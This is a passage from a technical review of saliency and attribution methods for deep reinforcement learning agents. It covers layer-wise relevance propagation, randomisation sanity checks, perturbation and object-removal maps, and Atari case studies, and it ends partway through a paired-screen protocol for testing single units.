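If the screens in the last two rows hardly ever occur, training provides little reason to prefer one version over the other. In the second version, a negative attribution for the wall would be correct, because the wall does lower that network's value output. But that would not show that walls are bad for the player or that the agent avoids them. The explanation is plausible, but the developers didn't test it by separating the features.

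Unusual frames are harder to interpret. At one point the value dropped from 94% to 85% for a single time step because the network misidentified the player, crouching against a mottled background, as a buzzsaw. The map placed the main effect on the player, but most of the other factors also had large positive and negative attributions in that frame. The developers had no good explanation beyond the possibility that features interact in more complicated ways.

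The factors also miss a significant part of the attribution in such frames, because NMF gives every frame equal weight and a few strange frames among thousands barely affect which factors it finds. The remainder is displayed as a separate "residual" feature. The maps are therefore hardest to read in some of the frames where the network makes a mistake, which are often the ones a researcher most wants to understand.

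### Passing relevance from a unit to pixels

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) can continue the calculation down to the screen. It starts by giving a chosen unit or output an amount of relevance, then divides that amount among the units that fed into it. Each of those units divides its share in the same way, and the process continues until the relevance reaches the pixels. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, set out the steps for a DQN. A common rule counts only the inputs that raised the unit's activation:

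$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_i (a_i w_{ik})^+}\,R_k$$

Here *R<sub>k</sub>* is the relevance of unit *k*, *a<sub>j</sub>* the activation of an input *j*, *w<sub>jk</sub>* the weight between them, and the plus sign replaces negative products with zero. The shares add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

For example, suppose a unit has three inputs and no added constant. Multiplying each input's activation by its weight gives 4, −3 and 2, so the unit's activation is 3, and it starts with a relevance of 3. The lower rows of the table show four ways to divide that relevance among the inputs.

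| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Share by all products | 4 | −3 | 2 |
| Share by positive products only | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Everything to the largest product | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Share by squared weights | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 |

In many networks, the rule that uses all products gives the same map as the gradient multiplied by the input. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) note in *When Explanations Lie* that this happens when a network has only ordinary layers, max-pooling and the usual step that sets negative values to zero. The positive rule gives different maps, but it can't show which inputs lowered a unit's activation. In the example, input 2 lowered the activation from 6 to 3 but receives no relevance.

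Huber and colleagues made the maps more selective by using the largest-product rule in the later convolutional layers of a Pac-Man agent. On the same frame, the positive rule highlighted nearly every object in the game, while their version highlighted the area around the player. Both maps came from the same agent and the same decision, so the difference is entirely due to the rule.

LRP maps also look clearer than gradient maps. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel so that the ball gets behind the wall. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) compared the two methods on agents trained on this game. The gradient maps highlighted the general area of the ball but not the ball itself, and gave no weight to the tunnel. The paper presents this as an advantage of LRP. But a sharper map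 isn't necessarily more accurate, and the network may be sensitive to pixels around the ball.

### Adding up relevance over game objects

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) turned LRP maps into numbers to compare many agents. Their Atari agents use the standard network. The maps start from its 512 dense units, which have no positions on the screen, rather than from convolutional channels.

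They first trace the output back to the dense layer and keep the smallest set of units that accounts for at least 90% of the relevance. For each of these units, they start again with a relevance of 1 and trace it back to the pixels, which gives one pixel map per unit. They then add up the relevance on each labelled object, such as the ball or the paddle:

$$h(o)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{k\in S}R_k(x)\sum_{p\in o}R^{(k)}_p(x)$$

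Here *X* is the set of game inputs, *S* the selected units, *R<sub>k</sub>* the relevance of unit *k* to the output, and *R*<sup>(*k*)</sup><sub>*p*</sub> the relevance of pixel *p* in that unit's map. If one unit has a relevance of 0.6 with half of its map's relevance on the ball, and another has a relevance of 0.3 with a tenth on the ball, the ball's score is 0.6×0.5 + 0.3×0.1 = 0.33. Beylier and colleagues call the set of scores for all objects an attention profile.

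The profile adds the units together, so it doesn't identify which unit follows the ball. LRP is linear in the starting relevance for a given frame, so tracing the output through all the selected units at once would give the same total. The profile is therefore closer to an output map than to a set of labels for units.

Each profile uses 50 four-frame inputs in which every labelled object is present and no two overlap. The console's memory provides the positions of moving objects. The inputs come from both trained and untrained agents and stay the same throughout training, so any change in an agent's profile must come from changes in its weights.

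### Four algorithms on four Atari games

Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. Two of the algorithms, A2C and PPO, are actor-critic methods. The others are DQN and QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts a range of possible total rewards instead of only their average. All the agents had the same network architecture up to the output layer.

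In Breakout, relevance moved from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle early in training, before the scores improved noticeably. Later, the bricks' share of relevance rose to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed around 20% for A2C and PPO. Final scores don't explain this difference, since QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached about 400 points, while DQN reached only about 200.

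The profiles differed by algorithm in all four games. The team measured this with a statistic that is 0 if agents trained with the same algorithm are no more alike than other agents, and 1 if the groups are completely separate. It ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. The *p*-value was 0.01 in every game, the lowest possible with 99 random reshufflings. Each algorithm also had its own training settings, so the differences don't come purely from the learning rules.

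To test whether the bricks marked as relevant affected how the agents played, the team changed the bricks' colour. DQN and QR-DQN lost almost all their reward at some stages of training, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above, which cover a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the four agents.

The team suspected that the difference came from the replay buffer, a store of past play that DQN and QR-DQN reuse in training. They varied its size from 100 to a million stored moves. Larger buffers raised the bricks' share from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents, but this is the study's best evidence for a cause.

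Shares for different objects in the same game are harder to compare. A profile adds up relevance over pixels, so a larger object tends to get a larger share. When the team doubled the size of the ball in a version of Pong, the ball's share was already much higher in an untrained network. A 60% share for the bricks therefore doesn't mean they matter three times as much as an object with 20%. Comparing algorithms avoids this problem because all the agents receive the same images.

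### Two balls in Pong

The team also built their own Pong game, in three versions, to study the effect of rewards. In the standard version, there is one ball, and the player gains a point for getting it past the opponent and loses a point for missing it. The second version adds another ball that earns no points. In the third, the player gains a point for hitting the extra ball and loses a point for missing it. The team trained 50 A2C agents on each version.

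Agents in the second version had most of their relevance on the original ball and some on the worthless extra ball. In the third version, the extra ball had the larger share. The separation between these two groups was 0.97, almost complete. The team attributes this separation to the rewards, but the extra ball also moves differently in the two versions, bouncing off the opponent's paddle in the second and passing through it in the third.

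To test behaviour, the team ran 20 trained agents from each version through 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often chose the ball with the larger share in their profiles. Those trained with the worthless ball still hit it sometimes, which is consistent with its remaining share.

Swapping the colours of the balls changed neither the profiles nor the preferences. This control is weaker than it seems because the agents receive greyscale images. The usual conversion gives the white and yellow balls similar brightness levels, about 236 and 226 out of 255. An agent probably distinguishes them mostly by their movement over the four frames.

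### How well the saliency methods agree

Beylier and colleagues repeated their main comparisons with three other methods. The first was the plain gradient. The second, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients from 20 copies of the input with random noise added. The third blurs parts of the screen and measures the change. All three reproduced the high share for bricks in DQN and QR-DQN agents and the preferences for one ball or the other in Pong.

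In PPO and A2C agents, SmoothGrad gave the bricks a larger share of the relevance than the other methods did, perhaps because it spreads relevance from the ball and the score display into the bricks. In the team's own Pong versions, the three methods put more than 60% of their relevance on the background, while LRP put most of its relevance on objects. The three methods also gave the agent's displayed score a larger share than LRP did. The team suggests that relevance from the player's paddle spreads onto the score when the paddle is near the top of the screen.

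Unlike LRP, the alternative methods show what affects the dense layer as a whole, without weighting its units by their relevance to the output. A unit that responds strongly to bricks still counts even if it doesn't affect the output. The methods' agreement with LRP therefore supports the claim that DQN's dense units depend on bricks, but is weaker evidence about whether the output depends on those units.

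### Maps that barely change when the weights are random

A more basic objection is that some backward methods produce much the same map whatever the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers by replacing the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back toward the input, and comparing the maps before and after each step. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change substantially.

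Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. *Guided backpropagation*, which calculates a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back, failed because its maps hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without using a trained network.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the positive and negative signs were scrambled almost immediately. The outline remained because these methods multiply the gradient by the pixels.

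The CoinRun maps have a similar weakness, because they multiply the gradient by the activations of layer 2b. An inactive unit gets no attribution, whatever the later layers do. If those layers had random weights, the colours would probably still appear where channels are active, including on coins and buzzsaws. The sign and relative size of an attribution are therefore better evidence of what the later layers have learned than its location is. The developers also checked the maps by editing the network's weights.

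Sixt and colleagues found that LRP with the positive rule also fails the test because the rule always divides relevance into positive shares. Repeating this division layer after layer makes different starting points converge. For example, in a network with two units per layer, the first unit in every layer might pass 70% of its relevance to the left unit below and 30% to the right, while the second passes 40% to the left and 60% to the right.

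| Layers passed | Starting from the first unit (left, right) | Starting from the second unit (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| 1 | 70%, 30% | 40%, 60% |
| 2 | 61%, 39% | 52%, 48% |
| 3 | 58%, 42% | 56%, 44% |

After three layers, the starting relevance values hardly affect the resulting map. Negative shares can prevent this, which is why ordinary gradients don't have the problem. In a classifier with only six layers, Sixt and colleagues started the positive rule from random relevance values and compared the resulting maps. Their median similarity was above 0.999999, on a scale where 1 means that two maps differ only in overall strength. The team also found that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were randomized. The corrected maps still did not depend on the later layers.

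### Replies to the randomisation test

Some researchers argue that the randomisation test can fail a method unfairly. Even random filters preserve the layout of the image, so a map that marks the same object before and after randomisation may be right both times. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) designed tasks to remove this confounding, and guided backpropagation did as well on them as the plain gradient. Resolution also affects the result. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) points out that coarse maps look alike before and after randomisation simply because they contain little detail.

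The choice of similarity measure can also change the test's result. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of a classifier and compared the maps from a variant of LRP. The pixel rankings barely changed, with a correlation of about 1.00, but a measure of structural similarity fell to around 0.5. The criticism of the positive rule still holds despite these replies, because the convergence that Sixt and colleagues describe follows from the rule's mathematics. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative.

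### Randomisation tests on game agents

Huber and colleagues ran the test on their Pac-Man agent, using 1,000 game states. The LRP maps depended on the trained weights, but too little on those of the two dense layers. As a result, the maps don't distinguish well between actions, so a map for "move left" may look much like one for "move right". *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) reports that maps made by altering the screen mostly passed the same test on four Atari agents.

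This result matters for the attention profiles because Beylier and colleagues use the positive rule in the dense layers and most of the convolutional ones. Agents with different weights got very different profiles from the same 50 inputs, so the profiles can't be mere edge detection. But those differences could come mainly from the convolutional layers, with too little influence from the layers that choose the action. Repeating the analysis with gradients avoids the convergence but leaves out the output layer. The strongest evidence that DQN agents rely on the bricks' appearance is therefore their loss of reward when the bricks change colour, a test that doesn't depend on any map.

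A map for a single unit needs a different test. Layers above the unit don't affect its activation, so randomising them shouldn't change its map. A researcher can instead randomise the layers between the unit and the pixels, or trace two units of the same layer back on the same frame and compare the maps. If the maps are nearly identical even though the units respond to different things, the method has lost the information needed to link each unit to its own part of the screen. This risk may be smaller in an Atari network than in Sixt and colleagues' classifiers, because relevance from a dense unit passes through only one dense layer and three convolutions, and convolutions mix relevance over limited areas.

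## Altering the screen to test what units and saliency maps respond to

Backward methods estimate how an output or a unit depends on the pixels without changing any of them. A more direct test is to change some pixels, run the network again and measure the difference. This works for a value, an action or a single unit's activation, and it needs no rule for dividing relevance among the inputs. A researcher can blur a small area, paint over an object, or change the game itself and have it draw a new screen. These edits can lead to different conclusions about the same unit because the result depends on what replaces the original pixels.

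### Blurring a small area

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small area of the screen at a time. Their agents were actor-critic networks with memory that played Atari games from 80×80 greyscale frames. For a blur centred on pixel (*p*, *q*), the edited frame is

$$\Phi(I,p,q)=I\odot(1-M_{p,q})+A\odot M_{p,q}$$

Here *I* is the current frame and *A* is a copy of it blurred all over, with a spread of 3 pixels. The mask *M* is largest at the chosen pixel and fades towards zero with a spread of 5 pixels, so only the area around (*p*, *q*) becomes blurred. The score is half the squared change in the policy's outputs:

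$$S_\pi(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\lVert \pi_u(I)-\pi_u(\Phi(I,p,q))\rVert^2$$

where *π<sub>u</sub>* lists the score of every action before the network converts the scores into probabilities. Putting the value output in its place gives a map for the value. The team calculated the score at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 edited frames per map and a separate run of the network for each. Beylier and colleagues chose LRP partly to avoid this cost.

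For unit (*i*, *j*) of channel *k*, the same edit gives

$$S_{k,ij}(p,q)=a_k(i,j;\,I)-a_k(i,j;\,\Phi(I,p,q))$$

Leaving out the square keeps the sign, so a positive score means the sharp version of the patch raised the unit's activation. These agents have four convolutions, each 3 wide with a stride of 2, so a unit in the last convolutional layer has a receptive field 31 pixels wide. A blur well outside that field should not change the unit's activation, and a change points to a mistake in the code or in the receptive-field calculation.

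Greydanus and colleagues also tested their maps on agents for which they knew what the maps should highlight. They added a few "hint" pixels to the top of each frame that encoded the move an expert agent would make, then trained new agents to copy the expert. Control agents got random hints. In all three games, the maps clearly distinguished the agents that could use the hints from those that couldn't. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that this is the only case in which Greydanus's team verified a map, and that the team had inserted the feature itself. It is also an easy case, because the hint alone determines the right move, whereas a ball or an enemy is usually only one of several objects that affect it.

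### Painting over an object

A blur ignores where objects begin and end. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, worked with whole objects instead. They located the objects by template matching, which slides a small picture of an object over the screen and looks for close matches. They then painted over one object at a time in the background colour and recalculated the Q-value of the agent's chosen action:

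$$w=Q(s,a)-Q(s_o,a)$$

Here *s* is the original screen and *s<sub>o</sub>* is the screen without the object. The score *w* is positive if the object raises the predicted reward and negative if it lowers it. For a unit, the equivalent score is its activation on *s* minus its activation on *s<sub>o</sub>*. If the network takes four frames as input, the object has to be absent from all of them. Otherwise it vanishes between frames, which may itself cause a response.

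The team tested whether people could read these maps. Forty participants watched short clips of Ms. Pac-Man and judged whether a set of maps came from the same clip. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test did not check whether the maps describe the agent correctly.

### A unit for which blur and removal disagree

Suppose a unit adds up the brightness of nine pixels in a row, and a ball one pixel wide with a brightness of 9 crosses a black background. The blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours. The last column shows a different unit, which doubles the middle pixel, subtracts the pixels on either side, and sets negative results to zero.

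| Screen | Pixels | Brightness unit | Contrast unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 0 0 9 0 0 0 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Ball blurred | 0 0 0 3 3 3 0 0 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Ball removed | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |

Blurring the ball doesn't change the brightness unit's activation, while removing it lowers the activation from 9 to 0. A blur map would suggest that the ball doesn't affect the unit, and an object map would suggest that only the ball does. Both measurements are correct, because the activation depends on whether the ball is in the unit's field but not on exactly where. Greydanus and colleagues describe their blur as making the network less certain of an object's location, so it suits units that encode precise positions and can miss units that encode only presence. Blurring also has almost no effect on the inside of a large, evenly coloured object such as a wall, because averaging identical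 pixels leaves them unchanged.

### Counting only what affects the chosen action

Removing an object may change the predicted reward of every action. In that case, the object affects the value of the situation but doesn't explain why the agent chose one action over another. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess example in which removing the white queen lowers the value of every move, although the queen has no part in the tactic the program plays. The paper's method, SARFA, edits the screen or board as earlier methods do but scores the result differently.

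It first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to one:

$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}},\qquad \Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$$

where *â* is the chosen action and *s′* the edited screen. If all the Q-values fall by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δ*p* is zero. SARFA then calculates the shares again without the chosen action and measures how much the edit changes them, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical. The final score is low if either part is low:

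$$K=\frac{1}{1+D},\qquad S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

Suppose an agent has Q-values of 2 for left, 1 for right and 1 for staying put, so it goes left. The table compares three scores for three objects. The first score applies the formula of Greydanus and colleagues to the Q-values.

| Object removed | New Q-values (left, right, stay) | Half the squared change | Fall in Q for "left" | SARFA |
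|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 |
| C | 2, 3, 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.46 |

SARFA scores object A at zero, as intended, but it scores object C highest, even though removing C only makes going right more attractive. Puri and colleagues want such objects to score low, but the discount *K* is too weak here. With only two other actions, equally good before any object is removed, *K* can't fall below 0.59. Chess has many more legal moves, so the discount can be much stronger there. It is also debatable whether object C should score low, because if it is an enemy on the right, many people would call it the reason for going left.

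Puri and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from chess. Forty players solved 72% of puzzles with SARFA maps, 57% with no map, and 41% and 25% with maps scored in the style of Greydanus and colleagues and Iyer and colleagues, respectively. The paper's text describes the Iyer-style maps as slightly better than no map, which its figures contradict. The paper offers only example images for Atari. A map that marks the key pieces will help a player whether or not the program relied on them, so the puzzle results don't establish that the maps show what the program relied on.

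A researcher can apply the same idea to a unit, which has no chosen action, by comparing channels. If removing a coin changes every channel at that location by a similar proportion, the coin has no special link to the channel under study.

### Changing the game and redrawing the screen

The most realistic edit changes the game's internal state and lets the game draw the result, with correct colours, shadows and overlaps. For Atari games, researchers can do this with ToyBox, a set of rewritten games in which they can set the position of every object, or with HackAtari, which overwrites bytes in the memory of the original games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) introduced HackAtari, which offers more than 224 variations on 33 games.

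Blüml and colleagues use Pong to show what such a test can add to a saliency map. Maps for PPO agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agent follows all the relevant objects. Earlier work they cite found that the agent instead uses the opponent's paddle to estimate the height of the ball. The computer opponent moves up and down with the ball, so in normal play the paddle and the ball give nearly the same information. To separate the two, HackAtari can freeze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. Agents play worse when the opponent is hidden or behaves differently, even though the ball is as visible as before.

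A drop in score could also mean that the changed game is harder, so Blüml and colleagues had people play 15 games and their variations. After briefly practicing the original, people did better on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. An agent with the IMPALA network lost more than half its performance in 10 of them, and the other convolutional agents lost more overall. The test shows that agents depend on details people don't need, but it doesn't identify which units respond to those details.

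Maier and colleagues have extended this control over the game by rebuilding the Atari console as a program that can also calculate gradients. Their versions match the reference emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel on all 64 supported games. A researcher could use them to calculate how each pixel depends on each byte of memory, and so know exactly what an edit changed. So far the team has demonstrated this only on the console itself, not on trained agents.

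### Forty-six claims about Atari agents

It is easy to read a strategy into a saliency map. In Breakout, Greydanus and colleagues noticed that their value map suddenly began to mark the far left of the brick wall and continued to do so for 70 frames. They described this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode", in which it digs through the wall.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how often researchers test such interpretations. Of 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods, 11 used maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour. Every claim was based on reading the marked areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also offered an explanation of why the agent behaved as it did. Only three had further experimental support.

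One of the three findings was Rupprecht and colleagues' result about their Seaquest agent and its oxygen supply. The other two came from researchers who changed the game. When they placed an extra pellet beside a Ms. Pac-Man agent's usual route, the agent left it and continued with its memorised moves. When they turned a triangular formation of enemies upside down in Space Invaders, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them.

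Atrey and colleagues also object that some claims can't be tested. One paper in the survey explains that a Seaquest agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, without specifying what would count as evidence against this. They recommend stating separately which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should follow. They also divide the possible tests into three types.

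| Type of edit | Pixels | Game state | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Stays the same | Stays the same | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Stays the same | Reflecting the screen |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes as well | Moving the player to a new place |

A fat-hand edit is meant to change one thing but also changes something else that matters. Most saliency methods use distortions, while claims about strategy concern objects and situations. Atrey and colleagues therefore used ToyBox to make changes that should leave a claimed concept intact, and checked whether the saliency stayed with that concept. They trained A2C agents with the standard Atari network on Breakout and on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, and made gradient, blur and object maps for each edited screen.

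### The tunnel in Breakout

In one Breakout frame, the blur map strongly marked a gap, or tunnel, in the bricks. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, the saliency should follow the tunnel when it moves. The team reflected the bricks from left to right, then the ball and paddle as well, but the same saliency pattern didn't appear around the moved tunnel in either case. They also slid the bricks sideways in small steps. The saliency on the tunnel weakened as the bricks moved left and strengthened as they moved right. The paddle's position on the right might have explained this, but the pattern still wasn't symmetrical after they moved the ball and paddle to the far left.

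This refutes the general claim for this agent, since neither the presence of a tunnel nor its position relative to the ball and paddle is enough to produce the saliency. The agent may still aim at tunnels in the places where it normally digs them. An agent that always digs on the same side has hardly ever played with a tunnel on the other, so the reflected screen may be unfamiliar even though the game drew it. The relevant concept for such an agent might be "gap on this side", which a reflection doesn't preserve. The experiment also measured only saliency, not where the agent sent the ball.

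The result is also weak evidence about what individual units respond to, because the maps explain the network's outputs and the standard network's dense layer has separate weights for every location. A convolutional channel could respond to the gap wherever it appears, while the dense layer uses that response on only one side of the screen. The saliency would then fail to follow the tunnel even though the channel's activity did. Recording the channel's activation on the same edited screens would distinguish this case from one in which no channel detects gaps.

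### The score display and the enemies in Amidar

The second case study concerns the score printed on the Amidar screen, which was often as salient as the player. The team suspected that the agent used it as a guide to where it was in its route. They changed the displayed score in four ways over the first 1,000 steps of play, with 50 runs of each:

| Edit | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | The score returns to 0 every 5 to 20 steps |
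| Random | A new number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Fixed | One number from 0 to 200 for the whole game |
| Decreasing | A score that starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 per step |

All four edits lowered the agent's reward by different amounts, typically because the agent died early. But the saliency of the score changed over time in nearly the same way in every version, so its strength didn't indicate how much an edit would harm the agent. The maps still correctly indicated that the agent's play depended on the score display.

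For the object maps, the correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, too weak to be useful whether or not they are statistically significant. The paper's main text describes them as insignificant for all but one edit, while its appendix gives *p*-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those *p*-values are consistent with treating all 1,000 steps as independent, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the evidence for any correlation is weaker than the *p*-values suggest.

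In the third case study, enemies near the player seemed more salient than distant ones, which suggested that the agent had learned to respond to nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues measured the enemies' saliency and distance from the player over 1,000 frames, then moved the salient enemies closer and further away.

| Map | Correlation of distance and saliency in ordinary play | After moving the enemies |
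|---|---|---|
| Object | Between −0.28 and 0.12 | Between −0.06 and 0.04 |
| Blur | Between −0.32 and −0.19 | Between −0.13 and 0.13 |
| Gradient | Between −0.15 and −0.06 | No effect |

(The first row leaves out a value of −0.298, probably a misprint for −0.030, which would fit its *p*-value of 0.35.)

The paper reports no correlation between distance and saliency for any of the maps, but the blur maps do show one for all five enemies, so the viewers' impression was correct for those maps in ordinary play. Moving the enemies mostly removed the correlation. Only one enemy showed a significant effect, and it was weak. The simplest explanation is that something else, such as the stage of the game, affected both distance and saliency. But the other four enemies had smaller samples, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

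Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent but can't explain it without further tests. Their experiments support this for claims about strategy. They tested only one agent per game, so their results can't show how often such claims are wrong. They also didn't record any hidden units, so their results aren't evidence for or against labels such as "coin channel".

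### A benchmark of five methods

Huber and colleagues compared five methods that make saliency maps by altering the screen, using DQN agents that play Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. Besides the blur method and SARFA, they tested sliding a single-colour square across the screen; RISE, which covers the screen with thousands of random masks and averages the results; and LIME, which hides irregular regions of similar pixels.

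Most of these maps passed the weight-randomisation test, but the blur method's maps hardly changed when the output layer's weights were randomised. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. Scoring only the change to the chosen action, instead of adding up the changes to all actions, solved most of the problem. This independently supports the criticism by Puri and colleagues.

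The second test starts from a screen made up entirely of replacement pixels. It restores the original pixels 84 at a time, about 1.2% of the screen, starting with those the saliency map ranks highest. If the map is faithful, the output for the agent's original action should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve of output against pixels restored. The team measured both the Q-value and the advantage, which is how much better the action is than the state's overall value. They used 1,000 states per game and two kinds of replacement pixels, black and random noise. The Pac-Man results below leave out LIME, which did best on Breakout.

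| Map | Q-value, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding black square | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

For the Q-value, the map made by sliding a black square was far better than a random map when the test replaced pixels with black, but worse than a random map when it replaced them with noise. A map made with a grey square instead scored 2.98 with noise and fell to about the random level with black. A good score therefore partly means that the map and the test used similar replacement pixels. Results also varied greatly between states, with a standard deviation of 3.2 for the score of 3.08.

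The best method also depends on what the map should explain. SARFA did best for the advantage with black pixels, and the sliding square did best for the Q-value. None of the SARFA maps the team examined marked the score display, while maps from the other methods regularly did. Both kinds of map can be correct, since a high score may predict future reward without favouring any particular move.

### Learned masks

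Newer methods train a second network to make the map. In 2025, Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, presented VisionMask, which takes a game screen and produces one mask per action. Each mask *m* has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the agent receives a mixture of the screen *s* and a replacement image *r*:

$$s_{\text{masked}}=s\odot m+r\odot(1-m)$$

Training leaves the agent's weights unchanged and rewards three properties. The mask for the chosen action should make the agent choose it again, while masks for other actions should not. The pixels outside a mask should leave the agent with no preference between actions. The masks should also be small, because a mask covering the whole screen would trivially preserve the choice.

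On Seaquest, the agent chose its original action on 99.6% of screens masked this way, compared with about 45% for both the blur method and SARFA. The comparison favours VisionMask, because its training optimises almost exactly this measure. The test also multiplies the screen by the map, so a heat map with mostly low values hides nearly everything. RISE reached 92%, but its maps were so evenly spread that they left almost the whole screen visible. A network trained to produce masks receives the whole screen, so it could learn to reveal whatever arrangement of pixels triggers the action, even if a different part of the screen caused the choice in ordinary play.

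Zuo and colleagues' three object-removal examples are more informative. Erasing a piranha plant that VisionMask had marked in Super Mario Bros. changed the agent's action from moving left to jumping right. Removing the car ahead in a racing game made the agent accelerate, and removing a shark in Seaquest made it stop firing. These edits test the mask's content directly, but three chosen examples can't show how often the masks are right.

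### Why replacement pixels cause responses of their own

An edited screen, like an image optimised from noise, may be unlike anything in training, so the network may respond to it in ways it never does during play. A convolution also needs a number at every pixel, so a researcher can't mark part of the screen as missing and can only replace it with another pattern for the filters to process.

For example, suppose a unit detects dark enemies on a grey floor by adding the two outer pixels of a row of three and subtracting twice the middle one. On empty floor, where every pixel is 4, its activation is 4 + 4 − 8 = 0. Covering the middle pixel with black gives 4 + 4 − 0 = 8. The edit was meant to remove information, but it created what the network treats as an enemy. An output map would then mark the empty floor as important. CoinRun agents seem especially prone to this error, because one misidentified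 its own crouching player as a buzzsaw on an ordinary game screen.

Using the local background colour reduces the problem. Zuo and colleagues compared replacement images in Super Mario Bros., using a test similar to Huber and colleagues' uncovering test, and got 67.5% with the game's background, 57% with a blur and 52% with black. Another approach is to train agents on frames with blank areas. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025), everything except the objects is masked out of the training frames, so painting over an object produces an image much like those the agents saw in training.

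Replacing parts of an image with black pixels can disrupt a network so much that good and bad saliency maps get similar scores. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured this effect in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, using a network that classifies breast scans. They hid the most salient parts of each scan first and measured how much of the network's confidence remained, so lower scores are better. With black replacement pixels, every method scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random map scored 0.355. Their network is a transformer, so it can also skip the hidden parts altogether. When it did, the best methods scored 0.336 and the random map scored 0.512. A convolutional network can't skip pixels, so for a game agent the closest equivalent is to have the game draw the screen without the object.

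### A paired-screen protocol for one unit

A researcher who can edit the game state can test a label such as "coin unit" with pairs of screens that differ in one object. The control object that replaces the coin should be similar in size and familiar to the agent. In CoinRun, a buzzsaw could be the control.

1. Choose one unit, calculate its receptive field and any spatial offset, and write down what the label predicts for each edit.
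2. Collect a few hundred screens from the agent's own play, spaced far enough apart that they aren't near-duplicates.
3. Make edited copies of each screen by adding, removing and moving the coin, and by swapping it for the control object in the same place. Add, remove and move the control object in the same way.
4. Redraw each screen before the game advances, and subtract the two images of each pair to confirm that only the intended pixels changed.
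5. Record the unit's activation on both screens of every pair.

The effect of the coin's presence, compared with that of the control, is

$$E=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[a(s_n^{\text{coin}})-a(s_n^{\text{empty}})\Big]-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[a(s_n^{\text{control}})-a(s_n^{\text{empty}})\Big]$$

where the three versions of screen *n* have a coin, a control object or nothing at the same location. If the coin raises the activation by 5 on average and the buzzsaw raises it by 1, then *E* is 4. The individual differences matter as well, because an average of 4 could come from a steady effect or from a large one on a few screens.

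Each edit rules out a different mistake. The hypothetical activations below are for three units that respond equally to a coin beside the end wall. No number of ordinary level endings would be enough to distinguish them.

| Screen | Coin unit | Unit for any round object | Unit for the end wall |
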